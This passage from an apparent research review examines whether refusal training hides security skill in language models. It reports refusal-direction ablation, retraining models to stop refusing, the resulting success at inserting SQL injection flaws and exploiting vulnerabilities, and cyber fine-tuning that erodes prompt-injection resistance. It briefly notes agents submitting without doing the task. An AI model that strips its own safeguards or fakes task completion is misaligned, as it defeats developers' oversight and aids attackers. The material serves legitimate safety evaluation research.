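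However, the edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and neither became better at predicting. Stated confidence went up in Qwen and down very slightly in Gemma. A similar edit could plausibly also make a model more likely to name a line of code as vulnerable. Fafuła's study used different models from the same two families, so this is only an analogy.

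Fafuła also found two errors unrelated to refusal. The pilot compared stock and edited models that had been compressed with different methods, and its main finding did not hold when the study used uncompressed models. Later, an outdated prompt template supplied with one edited model garbled its instructions, which Fafuła discovered by comparing the exact tokens each version received. Li and colleagues also used publicly released models. Their edited Gemma had been compressed and converted to another file format after the edit, and they acknowledge that their comparison does not perfectly isolate refusal.

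Changes in general ability could also account for some of the gaps. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that average scores on five general and coding tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across 42 edited models, several of them made from the same stock Gemma. Many of the gaps in vulnerability analysis are no larger than these changes.

To check for such general effects, *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) included a random-direction control when testing three small Qwen models on 30 defensive prompts about repair, patch analysis and triage. The stock models averaged 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the refusal direction raised the average to 0.50, and removing a random direction raised it to 0.47. Both edits reduced refusals on these tasks from 17% to 11%. The edits differed clearly only on requests outside the authorised work, where removing the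 refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while removing a random direction left it at 10%.

Results from such small tests are also unstable. Removing the refusal direction lowered the largest model's security score from 0.61 to 0.53 in a pilot on 26 of the 60 prompts, but raised it from 0.39 to 0.54 on all 60. Li and colleagues had no random-direction control, so the cause of Qwen's gain is unclear.

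### Willingness and capability

Carleo and colleagues asked models to add a known flaw to safe code, a task that models have much more reason to refuse. This is one way to produce the reliably labeled examples of flawed code that researchers need to build vulnerability detectors. The flaw was SQL injection, which lets text typed by a user become part of a database command. The models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

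The test used 20 longer Python samples, mostly web applications, and 50 short ones. Every version of the model received each sample three times. Three scanning tools checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything flagged by at least one tool. The fourth column of the table leaves out the refused prompts.

| Model and samples | Stock: refused | Stock: success on all prompts | Stock: success on answered prompts | Refusal-ablated: success on all prompts |
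|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, long | 0% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B, short | 6.7% | 50.0% | 53.6% | 48.0% |
| 7B, long | 73.3% | 21.7% | 81.3% | 90.0% |
| 7B, short | 4.7% | 94.0% | 98.6% | 89.3% |
| 14B, long | 100% | 0% | none answered | 88.3% |
| 14B, short | 100% | 0% | none answered | 96.7% |

The 14B model shows most clearly how refusal can hide skill. It refused every prompt, so it scored zero, the same as a model unable to do the task. With refusal removed, it succeeded 88–97% of the time.

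The 3B model, by contrast, rarely refused, and removing refusal didn't help it. After the edit, it succeeded 25–48% of the time, compared with about 90% for the 7B model. When the 3B model failed, it often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the function. Carleo and colleagues conclude that willingness and capability are separate, and that removing refusal helps only when the model already has the skill.

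Refusal also depended heavily on the code included in the request. Given essentially the same instruction, the 7B model refused 73% of requests about the longer samples and 5% of those about the short ones. Anyone who tested only short samples would have thought refusal hardly affected this task.

### The 7B model

On the long samples, the 7B model answered some prompts and refused others, so its skill before the edit can be at least partly measured. It refused 44 of 60 attempts and succeeded in 13 of the other 16, or about 81%. The edited version succeeded in 54 of 60, or 90%. Carleo and colleagues treat these rates as a match and think the edit turned refusals into the results the model would have produced if it had complied.

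That is roughly what the gate hypothesis predicts, but 16 answers are too few to test it closely. The stock model succeeded on 13 of them, and two more successes would have brought it to 94%. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 57% to 93%, and even that is too narrow because the 16 answers include repeated attempts at the same samples.

The prompts the stock model answered may also have been easier or harder than the rest. If it tended to answer requests about simpler programs, 81% overstates how well it would have done on all 20 samples, and the edit would have raised success by more than nine points. If it tended to answer the harder ones, the edit may have had no effect or even lowered success. The published totals are not detailed enough to distinguish these cases. A better comparison would use the edited model's success rate on only the samples the stock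 model answered.

The short samples allow something much closer to that comparison, because the 7B model refused only 7 of 150 attempts. It succeeded in 141 of the 143 it answered, while the edited version succeeded in 134 of 150. Even if all seven refused attempts would have failed, the edit lowered the number of successes by seven. If they would have gone as well as the others, it lowered the success rate from nearly 99% to 89%. Answer quality fell for the 3B model too, on both sets of samples, although Carleo and colleagues note that its changes were within the variation between runs. The edit itself may therefore have done some damage, and the 14B model's 88–97% could understate its ability before the edit.

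### Did the edited models keep their skill?

The evidence that the edits left the models' general coding ability intact is fairly weak. Carleo and colleagues report that over 93% of the edited models' outputs were valid Python. That rules out a badly broken model, but valid code can still do the wrong thing. For example, 93–95% of the 3B model's outputs were valid, but most of them failed at the task.

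They also inspected some of the 14B model's programs by hand and found that it had left unrelated parts, such as the password handling, unchanged. They had no tests to check that the programs still worked. Before the experiment, they checked each edited model for refusals, fluency and valid Python, and edited it again if it failed. The high rate of valid code therefore partly reflects which edited models they kept.

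Another of their measures is less clear evidence of preserved skill. KL divergence measures how far the edited model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original's, with zero meaning no change. Carleo and colleagues report values of 1.39 to 1.57 and consider them consistent with preserved ability. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) describes a value of 2.09 after a standard edit of another Qwen model as severe, and obtained 0.04 with a more precise method. The two studies may have measured divergence on different kinds of text, so their values are not strictly comparable, but a change of about 1.5 is still hard to call small.

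The task is also a narrow test of security skill, covering one type of flaw, one programming language and one family of models. The request named the flaw and described the change to make, so the model had to make an edit but did not have to discover anything. Finding a flaw in unfamiliar code is closer to what a defender needs. In *Capable but Unwilling*, a set of slides from the summer of 2026, Carleo, Inamdar and colleagues call detection the task they are really interested in. They list as an open question whether removing refusal would help a model use what it knows about SQL injection to find such flaws.

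## Security agents with refusal intact and removed

Li et al. and Carleo et al. judged models on single answers to single prompts, but an agent works in a loop. A program called a harness gives the model a task and a set of tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The harness carries it out and returns the output, and the model chooses again. This continues until the model submits a result or reaches a limit on time or steps.

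### Why agents are a different test

A single agent task can take hundreds of steps. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents two hours for each of 898 vulnerabilities. The average number of calls per task ranged from 54 to 444, depending on the model. The model can refuse at any call, and small losses of skill add up over many steps, as they do in long chains of reasoning. An agent test can therefore reveal damage that would not show up in a single answer. But an agent can also fail in many more ways that are unrelated to refusal.

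Refusal rates measured in chat are a poor guide to what agents do. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the models refused 73% of hazardous requests in text but only about 19% when they operated a robot arm.

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as agents on realistic government, healthcare, power and transport websites, which they think agents should always refuse to attack. Six of the models refused at most 5% of the time. Refusals depended mostly on the wording of the request, and a model examined the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

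An agent's refusal rate depends on its harness, the software that runs the model, as well as on the model itself. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran several agent systems on a university network with the university's permission. Two of the systems refused the whole task and found nothing, while another system built on the same underlying models never refused.

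### Recognising a refusal in a long run

Agents can decline a task without writing a refusal. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, two Claude models often called the submission tool without having done the task. In *ExploitGym*, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 102 calls on the tasks it solved but only 54 over all tasks, so its failed runs tended to end early. For the other six models, failed runs were longer than successful ones. Opus 4.7 may have been declining tasks, or it may have judged them too hard, and the number of calls isn't enough to tell which.

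Logs can also record refusals that never happened. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 simulated attacks, the software logged 91 refusals by Claude, but all of them were error messages from an overloaded server.

A refusal does not always mean that the agent failed. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of finding flaws in mobile apps, 66 runs included a refusal or a block by the provider, but the agent still triggered a vulnerability in 11 of them. It had either saved its exploit before the block or continued afterwards. *CyberDualEval* accounts for this by recording refusals separately for each phase of a task.

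*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects more broadly to judging agents by whether they refuse or comply. Such a score doesn't separate whether the agent avoided harm from whether it did the task. A model that refuses more then appears less competent by definition, which suggests a trade-off between safety and skill that may not exist.

### Thirty security tasks and four model pairs

David and Gervais compared four stock models with edited versions that other people had published. They call the edited versions "less restricted" because the edits may have changed more than refusal. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4.

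The 30 security tasks used small pieces of code with planted flaws, in a sandbox cut off from outside systems. There were six tasks of each of five kinds:

- finding the flaw and its cause
- checking whether an input could reach it
- showing that it could be triggered
- checking that a patch blocked the trigger
- writing a report on how to fix it

A program checked whether each run had succeeded. Each version attempted every task five times, for 150 runs per version. Including the runs with two extra prompts for the stock Gemma 31B, there were 1,500 security runs.

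David and Gervais also ran 800 control runs on ordinary programming, using 12 everyday debugging tasks and 8 standard coding exercises. The table shows success rates, with the stock model first.

| Model | Security tasks | Everyday debugging | Standard coding exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 0.7% → 14.0% | 0% → 40.0% | 0% → 37.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 0% → 10.7% | 0% → 51.7% | 0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 5.3% → 2.0% | 0% → 0% | 2.5% → 2.5% |
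| Llama 8B | 3.3% → 0% | 1.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The less-restricted 31B Gemma model succeeded in 21 security runs and the stock model in one. Taken alone, this result would strongly suggest that refusal training was holding Gemma back. If every run were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 90,000 experiments. But the five attempts at each task are not independent, and a test that grouped them by task gave a probability of about 2.4%. The gap is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the number of runs suggests.

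Qwen and Llama showed no such gain. Qwen's fall from eight successes to three could easily be due to chance. The edited Llama seems to have lost much of its ability to use the harness. Tool errors caused 124 of its 150 runs to fail, compared with 35 for the stock model. A single-answer test would probably have missed this damage.

### Four conditions for a security-specific effect

David and Gervais set four conditions for a security-specific effect. The less-restricted version must succeed more often, and the stock version must show more refusals, suppressed actions or security-specific omissions. The stock version's losses must occur at necessary security steps, and there must be no comparable gap on ordinary coding.

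Qwen and Llama don't meet the requirement for higher success on security tasks. Both Gemma pairs do, but they clearly fail the comparison with ordinary coding, because the less-restricted versions gained more on coding than on security.

The security gain was smaller partly because two kinds of security task, showing that a flaw could be triggered and verifying a patch, were too hard for any version of Gemma. With those tasks excluded, the less-restricted 31B model succeeded in 21 of 90 security runs (23%), still well below its 40.0% and 37.5% on ordinary coding.

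Refusals can't explain the 31B result either, because the researchers found no refusals or suppressed actions in the 600 security runs with Gemma 31B. The stock model had no successes in 150 runs when told that the work was authorised and defensive, and one success with a prompt designed to reduce refusals.

The stock model did leave out more detail. It named the relevant function or other symbol in 41% of runs, while the less-restricted model did so in 81%. In one run the stock model opened the right file and wrote a plausible report on a path traversal flaw, but attributed it to the wrong function.

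Such omissions would support a security-specific effect if they occurred mostly in security work. David and Gervais gave every run a grounding score from 0 to 5, with one point for reading the expected file and one each for naming the right file, symbol, type of issue and piece of evidence. The less-restricted 31B model led the stock model by 0.64 points on security tasks, 1.94 on everyday debugging and 1.55 on the coding exercises. The gap was therefore smallest on security tasks, where refusal training should have had the largest effect.

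It is harder to judge whether the losses came at necessary security steps. Two language-model reviewers relabelled 120 of the Gemma runs without seeing the original labels. They always agreed with each other about refusals, but their labels for the main cause of failure matched the originals in only 37% and 47% of cases.

### Why did the stock Gemma models do so badly?

The stock Gemma models failed all 200 of their ordinary coding runs. It is hard to believe that this reflects their programming skill, especially since the stock Gemma 31B that Li and colleagues tested could write patches for real projects. On the security tasks here, stock Gemma 31B also did worse than Qwen, a much older model with less than a quarter as many weights.

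A problem with the harness seems more likely. In an earlier version, which accepted only correctly formatted actions, the stock Gemma 31B failed all 50 of its runs on ten tasks because of tool errors, such as listing the same files over and over. David and Gervais then changed the harness to correct some common mistakes automatically. The tool errors disappeared, but the stock model still solved nothing, while the edited, less-restricted model went from 5 successes to 10. Perhaps the edited model was better suited to this harness or came with different formatting instructions. Fafuła's stock-market study found an outdated prompt template in one edited model.

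A real effect could also fail the four conditions. If refusal training had made Gemma worse at all agent work, its security work would have suffered too, but the comparison with ordinary coding would rule out only a security-specific cause. Testing for this would require a version of Gemma that never had refusal training.

### DeepSeek and GLM on two benchmarks

A newer study, *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), avoids some of these problems by using stronger models and established benchmarks. It compared stock and refusal-ablated versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, two open Chinese models. Other people had made the ablated versions, and the researchers did not check whether the edits had reduced refusals. Credits from two companies covered part of the evaluation and storage costs, and Superagent Technologies, a security company that Zabihi and Pelaseyed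 founded and run, paid the rest.

One benchmark, CVE-Bench, tests whether agents can exploit 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications, both with and without a description of the flaw. The researchers dropped one vulnerability because its test environment did not work, which left 78 tasks. They also chose 120 tasks, each from a different software project, from the 1,507 real vulnerabilities that *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected from 188 projects. To pass a CyberGym task, an agent had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable program but not the repaired one.

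Every version attempted each task once. The table gives the four main comparisons, with differences in percentage points and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Tasks solved, stock → edited | Only stock solved | Only edited solved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 17 → 14 of 78 | 6 | 3 | −3.8 (−12.8 to +3.8) |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 17 → 19 of 120 | 7 | 9 | +1.7 (−5.0 to +8.3) |
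| GLM, CVE-Bench | 23 → 23 of 78 | 3 | 3 | 0 (−6.4 to +6.4) |
| GLM, CyberGym | 22 → 36 of 120 | 6 | 20 | +11.7 (+3.3 to +20.0) |

Only GLM's gain on CyberGym is statistically significant. The intervals for the other three results include both gains and losses of several points, so the edits may still have had an effect.

The models also had plenty of room to improve. Even the edited GLM solved 30% of its sample. The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the best score on the full benchmark rose from about 20% at the benchmark's release in June 2025 to 83.1% in April 2026.

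In a secondary comparison, the researchers gave both versions of DeepSeek more reasoning effort on CVE-Bench. The stock version solved 22 tasks and the edited version solved 14. This result does not support the idea that removing refusal releases hidden skill.

They also told the GLM models that the work was an authorised defensive evaluation in an isolated sandbox. Each version's successes on CVE-Bench fell from 23 to 21. If refusals had been lowering the stock version's score, and the statement had made it refuse less, it should have gained more than the edited version. But Campbell and colleagues had found that stating authorisation doesn't reliably reduce refusals.

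### How strong is the one significant result?

The paired test for GLM on CyberGym, known as McNemar's test, ignores the tasks where both versions succeeded or both failed. That leaves 26 tasks, of which the edited version won 20 and the stock version 6. If the versions were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is:

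p = 2 × [C(26,20) + C(26,21) + … + C(26,26)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.0094

Here C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 26.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed ran four main comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would be significant by chance. They corrected for this with the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised the smallest p-value from 0.0094 to about 0.037, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

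One task could change that verdict. If one of the edited version's 20 wins had been a tie, the split would have been 19 to 6 and the adjusted p-value would have been 0.059 instead of 0.037. The estimated gain would have fallen only slightly, from 11.7 to 10.8 points. Each version attempted each task only once, so a second attempt could easily have changed one outcome. The comparison suggests a gain, but neither p-value would prove or disprove it.

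### The same tasks on another serving route

Zabihi and Pelaseyed ran the main comparisons on fixed copies of the models, but they also obtained results from services that host stock and edited versions. On the fixed copies, the edited GLM was 11.7 percentage points ahead of the stock GLM on 120 CyberGym tasks. On the same tasks, the hosted stock version solved 69 and the hosted edited version 56, which put the edited version 10.8 points behind. Over all 1,507 tasks, it was 11.9 points behind.

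The 120 tasks were identical, so the choice of tasks cannot explain the reversal, but many other differences could. The hosted results came from a different harness with different limits and grading. The services also did not identify the exact weights they used, so their edited GLM may have been a different edit. The hosted edited GLM had more runs recorded as limited than the stock version (805 compared with 614), which may explain some of its failures.

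Grading alone can change scores substantially. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post from the benchmark's own team, ddkang reports that closing a loophole in the grading of nine tasks lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

The set-up affected the number of tasks solved much more than the edit did. Stock GLM solved 22 of the 120 tasks in the researchers' own runs and 69 in the hosted runs, a difference of 47. Within either set-up, stock and edited versions differed by at most 14 tasks.

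The stock version of hosted DeepSeek solved 717 of the 1,507 tasks and the edited version solved 716, but 429 tasks were solved by only one of them. Some of these differences may reflect real changes in skill that cancelled out in the totals. Others must be ordinary variation between runs, and only repeated attempts by each version could show how many.

### Did refusals cause the stock models' failures?

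If removing refusal helped because the stock model had refused, the stock model's failed runs should contain refusals. Zabihi and Pelaseyed found none in the 41 cases from their own runs, including the secondary comparisons, where only the edited version had succeeded. The stock model reached its step limit in 18 cases, had no recorded finish in 22, and ended the run itself in one, after 37 calls to the model.

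The runs that reached the step limit are some evidence against outright refusal, since the agent kept taking actions. But an agent could keep working and still avoid one necessary step, such as testing an exploit.

The audit can't rule that out, because it covered only parts of each run and could have missed a refusal in unexpected words. A program selected passages that contained certain phrases, and a language model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, then labelled them. The model did this twice for each of 650 stock runs, including the 41, and found no refusals either time. But in 570 of those runs, the material it received contained no visible text from the agent that matched the phrases. In 296, it received only instructions and a timeline of actions, with none of the agent's prose.

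The perfect agreement between the two rounds of labelling adds little evidence that the labels are correct, since both rounds used the same model, instructions and selected text. The sample also contained no known refusals, so we can't tell whether the model would have recognised one. A better audit would use complete transcripts and include some real refusals.

### Refusal or skill? The case of gpt-oss

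OpenAI studied the same problem with much more control over the model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version that almost never refused unsafe prompts but kept its general ability. For the security tests, they trained it further on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

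On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained version did better than human experts. But the released model never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove. The extra security training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, and the gain could have been due to chance. On harder exercises that simulated whole networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

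Most of the failures came from weak general agent skills. The model managed its time badly, misused tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues concluded that these problems, rather than a lack of security knowledge, were the main limit on its performance.

This is good evidence that refusals were not limiting gpt-oss's performance on those tests. It is weaker evidence about whether refusal training does lasting damage to skill, because the retrained version started from a model that had already been through refusal training. If that training had left a large amount of skill intact but suppressed, practice on 264 challenges would probably have brought some of it out, but it might not have restored destroyed skill as easily.

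Models have become much more capable since then. OpenAI judged that its best models in 2025 were well below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) rates both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at specialised security work.

On OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and Sol only 1.5%. Approved defenders can use Sol without the safeguards outside the model, but even then it completed only 2.0%, so nearly all of the refusals must come from the model itself.

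The differences on agent tests were much less one-sided. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits on *ExploitGym*. Sol was better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol also did best on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns. A model that refuses almost every advanced request in one test can evidently still do difficult exploit work in another. But these results can't isolate the effect of refusal training, because GPT-5.6-Cyber also had specialist security training.

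## Training refusal and security skill in the same model

Paired comparisons start from finished models, so they can't show whether refusal training had already reduced a model's security skill. Refusal training would do this if it disturbed weights that security work depends on, an effect researchers call interference. Interference can also happen in reverse, when later training on security data weakens refusal.

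### When two gradients conflict

Training lowers a loss in many small steps. The gradient of a loss is the direction in the space of weights along which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights a short way against it. For a small change Δ in the weights, a loss with gradient g changes by approximately:

change in loss ≈ g · Δ

Suppose a model had only two weights, the gradient of its refusal loss was (1, 0), and the gradient of its loss on security tasks was (−0.5, 1). The cosine between the two gradients is:

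(1 × −0.5 + 0 × 1) / (1 × 1.118) ≈ −0.45

A negative cosine means the gradients conflict. A refusal step of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.1, 0), which lowers the refusal loss by 0.1. It also raises the security loss by 0.05 (−0.5 × −0.1), so the model gets slightly worse at security.

The conflict does less harm if the developer trains on both kinds of data at once. The two gradients add up to (0.5, 1), and a descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the refusal loss by 0.05 and the security loss by 0.075. Refusal training is more likely to weaken security skill when it comes as a separate, later stage with no security examples to maintain that skill.

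A developer can also remove the conflicting part of the refusal gradient before taking the step:

(1, 0) − (−0.5 / 1.25) × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)

Here −0.5 is the dot product of the two gradients and 1.25 is the squared length of the security gradient. The new direction is at right angles to the security gradient, because 0.8 × −0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0. A step of 0.1 against it leaves the security loss unchanged to first order and lowers the refusal loss by 0.08.

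The formula is accurate only to first order because it treats the loss as having a constant slope. Real losses curve, and the gradients shift as the weights change, so small errors can add up over thousands of steps. The method also gives up more progress on refusal when the conflict is stronger. It keeps a share equal to 1 − cosine², which is 80% at a cosine of −0.45 but only 19% at −0.9.

Refusal training and security training probably conflict most on requests such as writing an exploit, where security training would make the model more likely to produce the exploit and refusal training makes it less likely. There is no obvious reason to expect a conflict in ordinary code review.

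### The alignment tax and the safety tax

Researchers have long suspected that making a model safer makes it less capable, an effect known as the "alignment tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model. Training on human feedback changes much more than refusal, so refusal can't account for all of these losses.

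In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of safety training. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from a Qwen model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In one version, every response had the same short thought followed by a flat refusal, while in another the responses contained long chains of thought. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

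| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After long reasoned responses | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Each stage of training undid part of the one before. Reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Training on short refusals then almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. Training on long responses lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions.

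The 31-point loss may have little to do with refusal itself. The training repeated the same brief thought 1,000 times and included no ordinary questions, so the model may have learned to stop thinking early, which would hurt its mathematics whatever the examples were about. It may also have refused some of the test questions, which would lower its score because it answered fewer of them.

*SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a method for avoiding the tax, defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. That definition attributes the whole drop to safety, although any further training can make a model forget. A useful control would train the same model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts and answers.

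The loss in performance also depends on how well the training data suit the model. The long responses came from a DeepSeek model, and when Huang and colleagues trained a related DeepSeek model on them, its GPQA score fell by only one point. Its rate of harmful answers also fell, but only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Training a third model, LIMO, on the same data lowered its GPQA score by eight points and didn't reduce harmful answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that data similar to a model's own output may do less damage.

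### Updates that spare other skills

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied gradient projection to real models in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They computed gradients on about 200 examples each of helpfulness and truthfulness, then removed the part of every safety gradient that lay along those directions. They recomputed the directions every few steps because the gradients shift during training.

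The table compares ordinary safety training with the projected version. Both consist of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. StrongReject tests how safely a model handles harmful requests, IFEval tests whether it follows instructions, and SimpleQA tests how well it answers short factual questions.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Ordinary | Projected | Qwen 2.5 7B: before | Ordinary | Projected |
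|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Projection restored nearly all of Qwen's ability to follow instructions and more than half of Llama's, and reduced safety only slightly. However, Qwen's MMLU score fell further with projection than with ordinary training.

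Sun and colleagues also report that projection raised Llama's average gain over ten tests from 19.7% to 33.0%. That figure is a poor summary because it averages relative changes. SimpleQA, where Llama's score rose from 0.3% to 3.3%, accounts for more than the whole improvement.

Simpler remedies reduced safety more. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama scored 97.3 on StrongReject and 57.1 on IFEval. Mixing in 10,000 general examples lowered the StrongReject score to 71.4 and raised the IFEval score to 58.6. Merging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones instead resulted in scores of 77.3 and 64.0.

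Projection mainly protects the abilities that the reference examples cover. Qwen scored 3.33% on SimpleQA before safety training and 1.57% after direct preference optimisation without projection. With projection, it scored 1.94% when the reference examples covered only helpfulness and 3.17% when they covered only truthfulness. Preserving security skill would therefore probably require security examples in the reference set.

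Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect a model's internal computations instead. They ran 1,000 ordinary examples of common sense, mathematics and code through the model and recorded the inputs K that reached each layer. They then allowed only those changes Δ to a layer's weights W for which ΔK is close to zero. If ΔK is exactly zero, the layer's output on the recorded inputs stays the same:

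(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

With this method, Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of harmful responses on one safety test fell from 41.9% to 19.5%. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, barely changed, from 24.07% to 24.05%. Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful responses fell from 34.2% to 16.8%, and its coding score was also almost unchanged.

Direct preference optimisation on safety labels lowered Llama's rate of harmful responses slightly further, to 14.8%, but cut its coding score from 13.4% to 10.7% and its GSM8K mathematics score from 75.4% to 62.6%. The same training barely changed Qwen's rate of harmful responses and slightly raised its coding score, so the effect on skill varies a good deal between models.

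Training a model to keep more of its skills can make it less safe. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of ordinary examples from 500 to 2,000, general scores rose and safety declined. Adding security examples might well make it harder to teach a model to refuse cyberattack requests in particular.

Developers can also change the responses they train on. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes models trained on the reasons for declining a request, without the statement of refusal. These models refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on both, and their compliance with harmful requests did not consistently rise across four model families.

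None of the studies by Huang, Sun and Niu and their colleagues included a dedicated security task. LiveCodeBench comes closest, but a model can get worse at finding flaws in programs without getting worse at writing them. MMLU includes 100 multiple-choice questions on computer security, too few to have much effect on the overall score. The size of any safety tax on security skill is therefore unknown.

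### When cyber training weakens refusal

There is more evidence about the opposite effect, in which security training weakens refusal. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 54,928 pairs of security instructions and responses. About 35% of the pairs concerned malware and 25% concerned phishing and other ways of manipulating people. The researchers later called the data "pseudo-malicious" because the pairs describe attacks in steps and pseudocode but contain no working harmful code.

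The safety tests used adversarial prompts in ten categories of risk from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. Every model became less safe in every category. Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks the model, fell from 0.95 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is fully secure. The same model's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 88.5% on 10,000 questions from CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge.

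The other models also improved on CyberMetric, but some of the gains probably don't reflect new knowledge. Phi 3 Mini scored only 5% on the short version of the test before fine-tuning, far below what guessing would give. It probably wasn't answering in a form the scoring program could read, and fine-tuning may have fixed that.

In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) repeated the safety tests on four models, using different software and 14,395 test cases. They also had another language model reword each training pair to add warnings about misuse, statements about the law and an explanation of defensive uses, telling it to keep the technical content. The table shows how often Mistral 7B failed tests in five of the seven categories.

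| Category | Before fine-tuning | Original cyber data | Reworded cyber data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Data and model poisoning | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
| Improper output handling | 8.9% | 50.1% | 5.4% |
| Embedding weaknesses | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
| Misinformation | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The other three models showed the same pattern. With the reworded data, failures fell below their original level in every category except misinformation, where they stayed somewhat above it.

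This suggests that the models became unsafe because they learned to answer attack requests without reservation, and that the security content did less harm. Experiments on emergent misalignment are consistent with this, since training on insecure code did not cause misalignment when the user gave a legitimate reason for the request. But ElZemity and colleagues report no security test scores for the models trained on reworded data. Those models may have stayed safe partly because they learned less about security.

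The failures also differ in kind. The tests for embedding weaknesses include questions about prime numbers and connections in graphs, and those for misinformation check whether the model invents software packages. A model that fails these tests has become less accurate, not less willing to refuse. The tests for improper output handling, which include malicious requests and slurs, come closer to measuring refusal, and the failure rate on them rose from 8.9% to 50.1%.

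### Reading safety scores alongside capability

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* how badly an automatic safety score can mislead. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. After one small Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice science questions, the automatic judge marked 48.7% of its most accurate version's answers as harmful, up from 27.0%. But models trained on these questions had learned to reply with single letters, even to harmful requests, and the judge often labelled such replies unsafe.

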